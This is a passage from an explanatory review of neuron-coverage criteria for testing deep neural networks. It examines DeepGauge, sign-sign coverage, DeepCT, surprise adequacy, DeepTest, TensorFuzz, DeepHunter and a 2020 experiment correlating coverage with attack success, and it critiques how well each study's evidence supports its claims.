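| TKNC, *k* = 1 | 62.2% | 63.5% | 64.9% | 66.2% | 64.9% |
| TKNP, *k* = 1 | 787 | 1,210 | 1,140 | 1,395 | 1,389 |

Nearly every coverage score rose. Ma and colleagues inferred that higher coverage potentially means a higher chance of detecting defects, but they cautioned that raising coverage does not necessarily reveal new defects.

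But each adversarial set also doubled the number of tests, and the experiment had no comparison set of 10,000 more ordinary digits. A rough calculation for SNAC suggests how much this matters. If test images resemble training images, a neuron's highest output over all 70,000 images is equally likely to come from any of them, so the chance that it comes from one of the 10,000 test images is one in seven, or 14.3 percent. SNAC was 13.5 percent on LeNet-4 and 14.9 percent on LeNet-5, although it was 38.5 percent on the tiny LeNet-1. Adding 10,000 more ordinary digits would raise the expected figure to 20,000 out of 80,000, or 25 percent. Only one of the eight adversarial sets for LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 raised SNAC above that.

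New digits would not be a perfect control, because the adversarial examples are altered copies of images already in the suite. Still, the rise on MNIST may have little to do with defects. Suite size is a much less likely explanation on ImageNet, which has over a million training images. Adding 5,000 BIM examples to 5,000 ImageNet photographs drove more of ResNet-50's neurons, which number about 94,000, beyond their usual range and raised SNAC from 4.7 to 13.1 percent.

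However, SNAC measures how unusual the neurons' outputs are, which does not always match whether an input causes an error. On VGG-19, another ImageNet network, FGSM examples raised SNAC from 4.6 to 10.5 percent. The same number of CW examples raised it only to 4.7 percent, although Ma and colleagues describe CW as arguably the most effective attack for the size of the changes it makes. They suggest that its small changes disturb the neurons less. Conversely, a picture of television static might score well on SNAC without revealing any fault that matters.

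### Sign changes in pairs of neurons

Sun and colleagues' own alternative adapts MC/DC, the aviation criterion that requires tests showing that each condition alone can change a decision. They treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. A neuron's sign is negative if the activation function replaces its sum with zero, and positive otherwise. Two tests *sign-sign cover* a condition neuron and a decision neuron if:

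1. the condition neuron has a different sign on the two tests;
2. every other neuron in its layer has the same sign on both;
3. the decision neuron has a different sign on the two tests.

Sign-sign coverage is the share of such neuron pairs that at least one pair of tests in the suite covers. Full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage of the decision neurons at *t* = 0, because a neuron that changes sign is normally active on one of the two tests.

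In an example from the paper, a small network has two inputs, and three condition neurons feed a decision neuron with weights 2, −7 and 1. These are the neurons' sums before the activation function:

| Input | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |
| Sign changes? | yes | no | no | yes |

The two tests cover the pair formed by condition 1 and the decision, even though condition 1 did not cause the decision's sign to change. Switching condition 1 off lowers the decision's sum only from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as positive. The sum falls to −14 because condition 2, which has a weight of −7, rises from 0 to 2. This could not happen in the bus-fare program, because a condition that stays true there has not changed at all, while a neuron's value can change a great deal without changing sign.

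Sun and colleagues say that they chose these inputs for easy arithmetic and that their test generator finds much better pairs. The generator looks for the smallest change to an image that produces the required signs. This limits how much the other neurons' activations can change but does not keep them fixed, so sign-sign coverage does not strictly show that one neuron independently affects another.

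A decision neuron can also change sign when none of its conditions does, so Sun and colleagues added three companion criteria. One accepts a large change in the decision neuron's value in place of a sign change. The other two require the condition layer as a whole to shift without any of its neurons changing sign. Of these, one requires the decision neuron's sign to change, and the other requires its value to change. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* describes later versions that require value changes in the conditions instead of a shift of the layer. For large networks, *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) applies the criteria to feature maps (each the set of outputs from one convolutional filter) instead of single neurons.

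A network with this activation function becomes linear once all the signs are fixed, so Sun and colleagues' generator takes an existing image, reverses the two signs it needs to change and solves a linear optimisation problem. On the ten digit networks it reached sign-sign coverage of 87 to 100 percent, and between 5.8 and 18.9 percent of its test pairs contained an adversarial example. They also made 100,000 random variations of one image for each network, changing each pixel by at most 0.1, and found adversarial examples for only one network. The comparison favours the generator, which did not have to stay within 0.1. It also provides little evidence about the criterion, because they did not compare suites with high and low sign-sign coverage.

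*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) includes a small comparison of that kind. It used 200 test sets of 1,000 images each, with varying shares of adversarial examples. The rank correlation between sign-sign coverage and the adversarial share was −0.54, so sets with more adversarial examples tended to have lower coverage. The experiment covered only one network and one attack because the criterion required too much computation for the main study.

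The method is demanding because the number of neuron pairs between two neighbouring layers is the product of their sizes. Two layers of 1,000 neurons each would have a million pairs. The largest of Sun and colleagues' ten networks had only 388 neurons but 23,602 pairs, and the generator produced 20,459 pairs of tests for it. Sun and colleagues got comparable results by considering only the ten conditions with the largest weights for each decision, which reduced the suite for that network to 2,806 test pairs.

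### Combinations of neurons in one layer

Sign-sign coverage links neighbouring layers, but it does not require particular neurons in the same layer to be active together, which was the gap in the blue-nosed clown example. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) introduced DeepCT to address this gap. In combinatorial testing, testers of ordinary programs try every combination of values for small groups of inputs instead of for all inputs together. DeepCT applies a similar idea to the neurons in a layer. If the nose neuron and the blue neuron are in the same layer, a suite has to activate both at once to cover all their combinations.

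If each neuron is either on or off, a pair of neurons has four possible combinations, so the six pairs in the layer of four neurons have 24. With *t* = 0, input A turns on neurons 2, 3 and 4, and input B turns on neurons 1 and 3. Each input covers one combination per pair, and the two inputs cover different combinations for every pair. The suite therefore covers 12 of the 24 combinations, although its neuron coverage is 100 percent.

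The number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the layer and the size of the group. A layer of *n* neurons has 2*n*(*n* − 1) combinations for pairs, which is 19,800 for 100 neurons and nearly two million for 1,000. For groups of three, a layer of 100 neurons has about 1.3 million. Covering every state of the whole layer would require 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations.

Each test covers one combination for every pair at once, so a suite needs far fewer tests than there are combinations. Testers can set an ordinary program's options directly, but in a network they have to find an input that puts two neurons into the desired states, and such an input may not exist. DeepCT keeps a table of the combinations it has covered and looks for the missing ones by random selection or by solving constraints. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) called it an open question whether this would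 work for large, complex networks, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) still warns that it needs a lot of computation on large models.

### Surprise as distance from the training data

Kim and colleagues objected that all criteria based on counting neurons reveal little about individual tests. Under KMNC, for example, any input that keeps every neuron within its training range covers exactly 1/*k* of the sections, whether it is an image of a clear seven or a barely legible one. If an input pushes a neuron beyond that range, NBC records that it did so but not how far. Kim and colleagues wanted a number for each input that reflects how much it differs from the training data.

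They start from an input's *activation trace*, the list of outputs a chosen set of neurons produces for that input. Input A's trace in the four-neuron layer is (0, 2, 4, 1). They record the traces of all training inputs and define the surprise of a new input in two ways.

*Likelihood-based surprise* (LSA) measures how sparse the training traces are around the new one. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell-shaped hill over each training trace and averages their heights at the new trace. With α(*x*) for the trace of input *x*, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*m*</sub> for the training inputs and *K* for the hill,

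*f*(*x*) = (1/*m*) · Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *K*(α(*x*) − α(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>))

LSA(*x*) = −log *f*(*x*)

An input is more surprising when its density is lower. The calculation is infeasible for all neurons at once, so Kim and colleagues used one layer at a time and left out neurons whose outputs hardly vary. For classifiers, they compared each input only with training inputs that the network assigns to the same class.

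*Distance-based surprise* (DSA) works only for classifiers. It takes the nearest training trace of the class that the network predicts for the new input, and calls the distance to it dist<sub>*a*</sub>. From that training trace, it then measures the distance to the nearest trace of any other class, dist<sub>*b*</sub>. The surprise is

DSA(*x*) = dist<sub>*a*</sub> / dist<sub>*b*</sub>

Suppose the nearest training trace in A's class is (0, 2, 3, 1), at a distance of 1 from A. The nearest trace to that one from another class is (2, 2, 3, 1), at a distance of 2, so A's surprise is 1/2, or 0.5. Input B has the trace (3, 0, 6, 0). Suppose the nearest training trace in its class is (3, 0, 4, 0), at a distance of 2 from B, and the nearest trace to that one from another class is (3, 1, 4, 0), at a distance of 1. B's surprise is then 2/1, or 2. It is higher than A's because B is further from the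 training examples of its class and the classes are closer together there.

*Surprise coverage* turns these values into a score for a whole suite. The tester sets an upper bound *U*, divides the values from 0 to *U* into *n* equal buckets and counts those that contain at least one test:

SC(*T*) = |{*i* : *U*(*i* − 1)/*n* < SA(*x*) ≤ *U* · *i*/*n* for at least one *x* ∈ *T*}| / *n*

Here SA stands for either kind of surprise. With *U* = 2 and four buckets, A falls in the first and B in the last, so coverage is 50 percent. The bound is necessary because surprise has no maximum, and extremely surprising inputs may be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign shown to a network that classifies animals. Each test fills only one bucket, so filling the 1,000 buckets that Kim and colleagues used takes at least 1,000 tests. Two very different tests can share a bucket, because the score records how far each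 lies from the training data but not the direction.

### What surprise predicted

Kim and colleagues found that the networks made more mistakes on more surprising images among the ordinary test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. This is better evidence than a rise in coverage under attack, because it concerns natural errors. However, the finding is about single inputs, and does not show that test suites with higher surprise coverage find more faults.

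They also used surprise to tell adversarial examples from ordinary images. They report the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the detector ranks a random adversarial example above a random ordinary image, so 50 percent is chance and 100 percent is perfect. With DSA over all neurons, the area was between 97 and 99.4 percent for the five attacks on MNIST, and between 72 and 93 percent on CIFAR-10. Results could depend heavily on the choice of layer. With LSA on the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, the area for the CW attack was 38 percent, below chance, because those adversarial examples were less surprising than ordinary digits.

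When Kim and colleagues added adversarial examples to the MNIST test set, surprise coverage rose from 29.5 to 62 percent with LSA and from 46 to 72.3 percent with DSA. This experiment has the same weakness as the one in *DeepGauge*, because the test set grew by half and they added no ordinary images for comparison.

Their last experiment tested whether surprise can help to choose extra training data. They trained networks further on 100 adversarial or synthetic images, drawn from the lowest quarter of the surprise range, the lower half, the lower three quarters or the whole range. Sampling from the whole range gave the best result in 13 of 23 configurations. In their highlighted example, accuracy on adversarial digits was 15.6 percent after training on the lowest quarter and 28.69 percent after training on the whole range. They report a gain of 77.5 percent, but these figures give a gain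 of 84 percent, or 13 percentage points. Only the whole range included the highest quarter, so the benefit may have come from the most surprising images rather than from variety. Kim and colleagues did not test the highest quarter alone, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

Zhang and colleagues wanted further research on how surprise relates to adversarial examples and natural errors, and on whether it can be used to locate the boundaries of a model's behaviour. Surprise coverage also requires the tester to make more choices than neuron coverage does.

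| Criterion | Unit covered | Needs training data? | Parameters | Cost of measuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Neuron | No | Threshold *t* | One run per test |
| KMNC | Section of a neuron's training range | Yes | Number of sections *k* | One run per training input and per test |
| NBC | Region above or below a neuron's training range | Yes | Optional margin around the range | One run per training input and per test |
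| SNAC | Region above a neuron's training range | Yes | Optional margin above the range | One run per training input and per test |
| TKNC | Neuron among the *k* strongest in its layer | No | *k* | One run per test, plus ranking each layer |
| TKNP | Line-up of strongest neurons across all layers (a count, not a share) | No | *k* | One run per test, plus storing each line-up |
| Sign-sign coverage | Pair of neurons in neighbouring layers | No | None | Comparing tests two at a time, or 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 tests |
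| DeepCT | Combination of neuron states in a layer | No | Size of the groups; when a neuron counts as on | A table of about 2*n*² entries for pairs in a layer of *n* neurons |
| Surprise coverage, LSA | Bucket of surprise values | Yes | Layer, variance cut-off, width of the hills, *U*, number of buckets | A density estimate over the training traces for each test |
| Surprise coverage, DSA | Bucket of surprise values | Yes, with predicted classes | Layer or layers, *U*, number of buckets | A search for the nearest training traces for each test |

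## 2018 to 2019: coverage as a guide for test generation, and the first objections

Coverage can guide the search for new tests as well as score finished ones. DeepXplore did this in 2017, using gradients to find inputs that activate unused neurons. Several other tools replaced the gradients with a simpler method from ordinary software testing. They changed inputs at random and kept those that raised coverage. The tools found thousands of errors, but by 2019 critics were arguing that coverage might have contributed little to finding them.

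### The coverage-guided loop

Programmers call the random alteration of inputs *fuzzing*. Two popular fuzzers for ordinary programs, AFL and libFuzzer, use code coverage to decide which altered inputs to keep. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, point out that this method has found many serious bugs in real software. Applied to a network, it works like this:

1. Pick an input from a pool, which at first contains only the seeds.
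2. Alter it, for instance by adding noise.
3. Run the network on the altered input and record the neurons' outputs.
4. If the input raises coverage, add it to the pool, so that later rounds can alter it further.
5. Check the network's answer against a rule, and save the input as an error if the answer breaks the rule.

Step 4 makes a large difference in ordinary programs. Suppose a program crashes only on files whose first three characters are "XYZ", and each character can take 256 values. Random guessing needs about 16.8 million attempts on average to get all three right at once. But if the program checks the characters one after another, each correct character leads to a new branch. The fuzzer keeps that file and works on the next character, so it needs only about 256 attempts per character, or 768 in all. It is much less obvious that activating new neurons also brings a search closer to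 an error.

Step 5 doesn't depend on step 4, because an input can break the rule without activating any new neuron. Researchers therefore can't tell from the number of errors alone whether coverage helped to find them. They need a control that runs the same loop with the same number of alterations but ignores coverage when deciding what to keep.

### DeepTest and the driving networks

In *DeepTest*, Tian, Pei and colleagues tested three networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which placed second, third and sixth in a self-driving competition run by the online school Udacity. Each network takes camera images and outputs a steering angle of up to 25 degrees to either side. The DeepTest program can change an image's brightness or contrast, add fog or rain, or blur, shift, enlarge, slant or rotate the image.

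Its guided search applies two changes at once to a picture, with random settings, and keeps the result if it activates a neuron that no earlier picture had activated (with *t* = 0.2). The program then alters the new picture further and reuses the changes that worked. After a fixed number of failures, it moves on to another picture.

To check the answers, Tian and colleagues used a *metamorphic relation*, a rule about how a program's outputs on related inputs should compare. Fog or a slight rotation should hardly affect the steering, so the network's angle for the altered picture should stay close to the human label for the original:

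(θ<sub>human</sub> − θ<sub>altered</sub>)² ≤ λ · MSE

MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered pictures, and λ sets how much extra error the rule allows. The paper scales angles from −1 to 1. On that scale Rambo's MSE is 0.05, so with λ = 5 the two angles may differ by up to √0.25 = 0.5, or 12.5 degrees.

With λ = 5, the program reported 6,339 errors:

| Source of the altered pictures | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
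|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple change | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Coverage-guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |

Nearly two thirds of these errors come from one network in fog, and they may all have the same cause. The count also depends heavily on λ. When Tian and colleagues raised λ from 1 to 10, errors from single changes fell from 23,391 to 3, and errors from the guided search fell from 1,148 to 597.

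At λ = 5, only 13 percent of the errors came from the guided search. The rest came from images that the program made without using coverage to select them. The paper's summary of this experiment nevertheless attributes more than 1,000 errors to coverage-guided images, a number the guided search reached only when λ was 1 or 2.

The guided search produced far fewer pictures. It generated 1,339 for the coverage measurements, and if the 820 errors came from these pictures, which Tian and colleagues don't state, about 61 percent of them broke the rule. But every picture combined at least two changes. Heavy distortion makes a network more likely to err whether or not the picture activates new neurons, and in some cases it may also have changed the correct steering angle. They checked the reported errors by eye and judged 46 of the 820 to be false alarms. They did not run a control that combined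 changes in the same way but ignored coverage, so their results can't separate the effect of coverage from that of distortion.

DeepTest compared the neuron coverage of guided and unguided pictures. In the part of Chauffeur that processes images, 100 original pictures activated 46 percent of the neurons. A set of 7,000 versions with one change each activated 75 percent, and the guided search reached 88 percent with 254 pictures. The guided search could also combine changes, so the comparison does not separate the effect of guidance from the effect of combining changes.

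Tian and colleagues expected that searching for inputs that activate new neurons would bring out more varied driving behaviour. To support this, they used Spearman's coefficient, which compares rank order, to measure the correlation between each picture's neuron coverage and the steering angle. The coefficient was −0.10 for Chauffeur, −0.11 for Rambo and 0.78 for Epoch, and they concluded that coverage is correlated with the diversity of inputs and outputs.

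That conclusion doesn't follow. Left turns have positive angles and right turns negative ones, so the figure for Epoch means that the network tends to activate more neurons the further left it steers. The other two networks show almost no such tendency. The correlation could also be zero for a network that activates one group of neurons for left turns and an equally large group for right turns, even though its behaviour and its active neurons would both vary a great deal.

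### TensorFuzz and the distance to the nearest neighbour

Odena and Goodfellow of Google Brain wanted a coverage measure that a few inputs could not exhaust and that would suit any kind of network. Their program, TensorFuzz, therefore uses no activation threshold. It stores the neuron outputs for each input in the pool, often from only the last layer or the one before it. An altered input counts as new coverage if its outputs are more than a chosen distance *L* from the nearest stored outputs.

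In the earlier four-neuron layer, input A gave the outputs (0, 2, 4, 1) and input B gave (3, 0, 6, 0). With *L* = 2 and only A in the pool, TensorFuzz does not add an input with outputs (0, 2, 3, 1), because its distance from A is 1. It does add B, whose distance from A is √18, or about 4.2. Neuron coverage at *t* = 0 is then complete and can no longer guide the search, but TensorFuzz can keep looking for inputs whose outputs are far from those of both A and B.

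This measure has no maximum, so it can guide a search but can't indicate how complete a test suite is. The user also has to choose *L*. If *L* is too small, nearly every input counts as new, and if it is too large, hardly any does.

Unlike Tian's team, Odena and Goodfellow ran a random search as a control in all their experiments:

| Error sought | Guided search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation in a digit classifier that does not produce a valid number | Found in all 10 runs | Not found in 10 runs of 100,000 samples each |
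| A digit that the classifier labels differently after rounding from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers | Found for 70% of the images tried | None found with as many alterations |
| A forbidden word in the output of a small language model | 6 of 10 words in 24 hours | 1 of 10 words in 24 hours |
| A word repeated too many times by the same model | Found | Found |

The first of these errors came from a deliberate fault in the code, where Odena and Goodfellow had used an unsafe version of a standard formula. The classifier still reached 98 percent accuracy, and no image in the MNIST data triggered the error. They note that gradients would be of little use in finding it, because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to an invalid one. The guided search may have succeeded because formulas of this kind tend to fail on extreme scores, which a search that collects unusual outputs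 will gradually reach.

In the rounding experiment, the two versions of the classifier agreed on all 10,000 MNIST test images. The guided search could change each pixel by at most 0.4, a limit meant to keep the digits recognisable.

These results are much better evidence for guidance than DeepTest's error count, but they are limited as evidence about neuron coverage. TensorFuzz measures distances between whole lists of outputs, so its success doesn't show that counting activated neurons would work. The paper also doesn't specify whether the random search could build on its own altered inputs. If the random search always restarted from the seeds, the guided search may have done better partly because it could accumulate many small changes, which keeping inputs at random would also have allowed.

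### DeepHunter and the choice of criterion

DeepHunter is a fuzzer that can use different coverage criteria in step 4. *Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a first version.

The choice of criterion affects how long the search can make progress. Once a search guided by neuron coverage has activated nearly all the neurons it can reach, it rejects almost every new input and keeps altering the same pool. With a finer criterion, the search continues to accept inputs, so changes build up over many rounds. If a finer criterion helps the search find more errors, this buildup may be the only reason, and a search that accepted inputs at random might do equally well.

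*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) tested a later version with five coverage criteria and four strategies for choosing the next input from the pool. Strategies that favoured diverse inputs generally raised coverage and found defects better than strategies that, like TensorFuzz's, favoured recent additions. The paper also reports that up to 98 percent of the altered inputs kept the meaning of the originals. This matters because if an altered seven looks like a one, a network that classifies it as a one has not shown a defect.

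In the reported experiments, DeepHunter outperformed TensorFuzz and DeepTest in coverage and in the number and diversity of defects found. Both of those tools also use coverage, so the comparison helps in choosing between coverage-guided tools but doesn't show whether the guidance is useful. The tools also alter inputs differently, which could account for some of the gap. The method nevertheless spread beyond research papers. Huawei (2019) included a fuzzer in its MindSpore software, with DeepHunter cited as its reference.

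### Li and colleagues' objection

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that the tools found so many errors because they were searching for adversarial inputs, and that high coverage was largely incidental. The four-page paper describes its experiments as preliminary, but its argument applies to every criterion that divides a network's activations into regions.

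Testing one input from each region makes sense if the network behaves similarly on all inputs in that region. *DeepTest* states this assumption and treats inputs with similar neuron coverage as one class. If the assumption were true, a correct answer on one input would be good evidence that the network is also correct on the rest of the class.

Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples are spread throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define. A region that contains a correctly classified image of a seven may therefore also contain a slightly altered copy that the network misclassifies. If a tester counts the region as covered after trying only the original image, the error goes undetected. For the same reason, a tester who searches for misclassified inputs will find them in almost any region, whether or not earlier tests have covered it, so finding errors while coverage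 rises is not evidence that the increase led to them.

Their experiments also showed that natural inputs are very sparse in this space. A set of ordinary photographs leaves most regions empty, so a tester has to alter the pictures to fill them. The resulting increase in coverage can be large but have little to do with the mistakes the network makes in ordinary use. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, Li's initial experiments with natural inputs found no strong correlation between a test set's structural coverage and the number of its inputs that the network misclassified.

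The objection fits DeepXplore, which uses gradients to search directly for disagreements and found more of them without its coverage term. It also fits DeepTest's error count, since most of those errors came from unguided changes. It fits TensorFuzz less well, because its guided search found invalid numbers and rounding disagreements that random search missed. Those errors were rare enough for guidance to help, at least compared with random search.

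*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives another reason for doubt about natural inputs. Neurons reflect the features that a network learned in training, so high coverage may only mean that the test set has the same biases as the training set. Sunny test pictures could activate every neuron of a network trained only on sunny roads without showing how it performs in rain, just as no structural measure could show that the bus-fare program ignored passengers over 65.

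### Is an inactive neuron like a line that never ran?

A fault in a line of code cannot affect a test that never runs the line, so low code coverage is a reliable warning, even though high coverage proves little. The same reasoning applies to neuron coverage only if an inactive neuron also has no effect on the result.

With a threshold above zero, an inactive neuron usually still affects the network's output. Suppose a network labels a picture a car whenever 2*a* − 5*b* is positive, where *a* and *b* are the outputs of two neurons. If *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.15, the sum is 1.2 − 0.75 = 0.45, so the network labels the picture a car. At a threshold of *t* = 0.2, the second neuron counts as inactive. But if faulty training had given it a weight of −9 instead of −5, the sum would be 1.2 − 1.35 = −0.15, and the network would get the car wrong. The test would then reveal a fault in a neuron that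 the coverage measure counts as uncovered.

The analogy with line coverage is closer when *t* = 0, the activation function turns negative sums into zero, and the outputs are not rescaled. An inactive neuron then passes nothing on, so a fault in its outgoing weight stays hidden, like a fault in a line that never ran. But the neuron may be inactive because its incoming weights are wrong. For example, a driving network could miss a pedestrian because a neuron that should respond to people stays at zero. The fault is then in the uncovered neuron's own weights, whereas when a program wrongly skips a line, the fault is in a condition that did run.

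Low neuron coverage is therefore weaker evidence of inadequate testing than low code coverage. Unlike a line of code that no test runs, a neuron that never exceeds *t* = 0.75 may still have affected the network's output on every test.

A test suite with high coverage can also miss combinations of neurons like the one in the blue-nosed clown example. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), Sekhon and Fleming ran DeepXplore at *t* = 0 and found that two inputs activated every neuron in LeNet-1. DeepXplore could still find many more errors after that, but neuron coverage was already at 100 percent and could not distinguish a suite that exposed these errors from one that did not.

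Testers of ordinary software respond to such gaps with stricter criteria, and Sekhon and Fleming proposed one for neural networks. For every triple made up of two neurons in one layer and one in the next, tests must produce all four on-off combinations of each pair. LeNet-5 has 651,720 such triples. On average across three digit-recognition networks, 550 generated tests reached 98.5 percent neuron coverage but only 31 percent coverage under the new criterion.

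Sekhon and Fleming also report that ten random inputs reached 8.9 percent on their criterion and 30.5 percent neuron coverage. They give the threshold for neuron coverage as 0, but 30.5 percent is exactly the average that Pei and colleagues published for the same three networks at *t* = 0.75, so the figure probably comes from there.

The new criterion is clearly harder to satisfy, but the evidence that it finds more faults is weaker. Of the 550 tests, 483 made the networks disagree, which Sekhon and Fleming took as support for their approach. But their search aimed for disagreement as well as coverage, as DeepXplore's did, and they did not run it without the coverage goal. Li's objection therefore applies to this result too.

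A stricter criterion also can't remove a more basic difference between networks and programs. A programmer can usually trace a fault to a few lines of code, so it makes sense to check whether the tests ran them. A network's mistake may depend on small contributions from thousands of weights, none of which is wrong by itself, so there may be no faulty part for the tests to reach.

### Coverage as a source of variety

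Supporters of neuron coverage could accept much of this and still defend its use in generating tests. Pei and colleagues had already argued that using coverage to guide the search finds more varied errors, even if it finds fewer. Tian and colleagues contrasted their work with adversarial attacks, which look only for errors caused by minimal noise. They wanted diverse failures under conditions that a car could meet on the road. If errors are as common as Li and colleagues believe, testers have even more reason to look for variety, because an unguided search could find the same weakness thousands of times.

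This defence is reasonable, but it requires evidence that errors become more varied as coverage rises. DeepTest's correlations between coverage and steering angle don't provide it, and 666 of the 820 errors from its guided search came from a single network. Xie and colleagues reported more diverse defects, but only compared with other guided tools.

Later evidence has not helped this defence much. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* compared several criteria in 2022 and found that many were not sensitive to a test suite's functional diversity or its ability to detect defects. If a measure barely responds to diversity, there is little reason to expect that maximising it will produce diverse tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues checked this more directly in 2020 by deliberately raising coverage while keeping the rest of the search the same, then examining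 the resulting tests.

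## 2020: an experiment that raises coverage and counts the defects

Harel-Canada and colleagues tried to raise coverage by varying amounts within two standard attack programs. They generated 2,095 test suites and measured how often the network misclassified the altered images, how natural the images looked and how evenly the network's predictions were spread across the classes.

### Raising coverage inside an attack

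The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) looks for the smallest change to an image that makes a network misclassify it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) limits how much any pixel may change and looks for the change within that limit that makes the network's error largest. Both use gradients, as DeepXplore does.

Harel-Canada's team added a term to each attack. With it, CW looks for the change δ to an image *x* that minimises

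α · *L*(*h*(*x* + δ), *y*) + ‖δ‖ + λ · Σ<sub>*l*</sub> div(out<sub>*l*</sub>(*x* + δ), *U*)

The value of *L* falls as the prediction of the network *h* moves away from the correct label *y*. The term ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any single pixel, and α balances it against *L*. The last term, which is new, measures how far the outputs of layer *l* are from a uniform distribution *U*, in which all neurons have the same output. When λ = 0, the search is the ordinary attack.

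The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when all outputs are equal and grows as a few neurons come to dominate. One way to calculate it is to take each neuron's share *p<sub>i</sub>* of the total output in a layer of *m* neurons and add up *p<sub>i</sub>* · ln(*m* · *p<sub>i</sub>*). For the four-neuron layer from the DeepXplore example, with input A in the first row and two possible altered versions below it, this gives:

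| Outputs | Divergence from uniform | Coverage at *t* = 0 | Coverage at *t* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 1 | 0.43 | 75% | 25% |
| 1, 2, 2, 2 | 0.03 | 75% | 75% |
| 2, 2, 3, 2 | 0.02 | 25% | 25% |

Evening out the outputs to 1, 2, 2 and 2 lifts two more neurons over the threshold of 0.5, as intended. The outputs 2, 2, 3 and 2 are more even still, but their coverage is low because rescaling subtracts the layer's lowest output, which leaves the three neurons that share it at 0.

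The added term is therefore a stand-in for coverage. According to Harel-Canada's 2019 master's thesis, an earlier version of the study with six networks, neuron coverage itself was too slow to calculate at every step of an attack. A single calculation took between 1 and 94 seconds, and an attack goes through thousands of steps.

The stand-in worked much better on some networks than on others. At *t* = 0.2, coverage changed as follows (the last column is worked out from the average percentage increases in the paper):

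| Network | Task | Neurons | Coverage of original images | Average after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet5 | Digits (MNIST) | 478 | 61.2% | 75.0% |
| FCNet10 | Digits (MNIST) | 3,206 | 16.8% | 26.0% |
| Conv1DNet | Digits (MNIST) | 35,410 | 12.7% | 13.8% |
| Conv2DNet | Digits (MNIST) | 15,230 | 23.9% | 26.1% |
| ResNet56 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 532,490 | 26.9% | 28.0% |
| DenseNet121 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 563,210 | 12.9% | 13.8% |
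| DAVE2 | Steering | 82,669 | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| DAVE2-N | Steering | 82,669 | 14.7% | 18.6% |

On the two largest networks, coverage rose by only about one percentage point on average. On DAVE2 at *t* = 0.75, coverage fell from 0.72 to about 0.60 percent. Much of the study therefore compares suites that differ very little in coverage.

Each suite had 100 images, with all classes equally represented before the attack. Harel-Canada's team varied λ from 0 to 100,000 and usually applied the added term to one layer at a time. They also used three pixel limits for PGD and, for CW, three levels of required confidence in the wrong answer. They measured coverage at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. For each of the 64 combinations of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds, they calculated Pearson's correlation between coverage and the outcome across the suites. They tested whether the correlation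 was positive and strong, defining strong as at least 0.7.

### Attack success

Harel-Canada and colleagues measured defects as the share of altered images that the network got wrong. Because the steering networks output an angle rather than a class, the researchers divided the angles into 25 two-degree intervals and counted an answer in the wrong interval as an error. An answer that is off by a fraction of a degree can therefore count as a defect if it falls in the next interval.

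Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strong and positive. Both came from FCNet10 under CW, where the result depends on the threshold:

| Network, under CW | *t* = 0 | *t* = 0.2 | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet5 | −0.20 | −0.23 | −0.18 | 0.07 |
| FCNet10 | −0.67 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| ResNet56 | −0.46 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| DenseNet121 | −0.83 | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.13 |

The four figures for FCNet10 come from the same suites with the same successes and failures. Yet a reader would conclude that coverage makes attacks fail if *t* = 0 but helps them succeed if *t* = 0.2. Nobody has a principled way to choose *t*, so this disagreement is a serious problem for anyone using neuron coverage as a guide. FCNet5, a similar network with half as many layers, shows neither pattern clearly.

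The evidence that coverage reduces attack success is weaker. Of the 64 correlations, 33 were negative and 23 positive, but most were weak and some were not statistically significant. The only strong negative correlation was −0.83, for DenseNet121. At *t* = 0, the original images already activated 96.46 percent of that network's neurons, and no suite added more than 0.06 percent, or about 330 of its 563,210 neurons. A larger λ probably both activated these extra neurons and weakened the attack, since so few neurons are unlikely to have made the attacks fail.

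The other eight combinations, for Conv1DNet and DAVE2-N under CW, have no correlation value. A correlation is undefined when either quantity is constant, so the success rate was probably the same in every suite. It may well have been 100 percent, as it was in about 23 percent of all suites. In that case, raising coverage did not lower the success rate, although the thesis labels such cells "uncorrelated" and counts them as evidence against neuron coverage.

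The cut-off of 0.7 also makes the result seem more one-sided than it is. On ResNet56, five of the eight correlations were between 0.5 and 0.6, which count as failures but might still be useful to a tester. However, nothing in the study would have let a tester predict that ResNet56 was the network on which to trust coverage.

### Naturalness

An altered image that doesn't look like a real photograph is a poor test, even if the network reliably misclassifies it. Harel-Canada's team measured naturalness without human judges, using two scores from research on image generators. Both rely on InceptionV3, a network trained to recognise the objects in ImageNet photographs.

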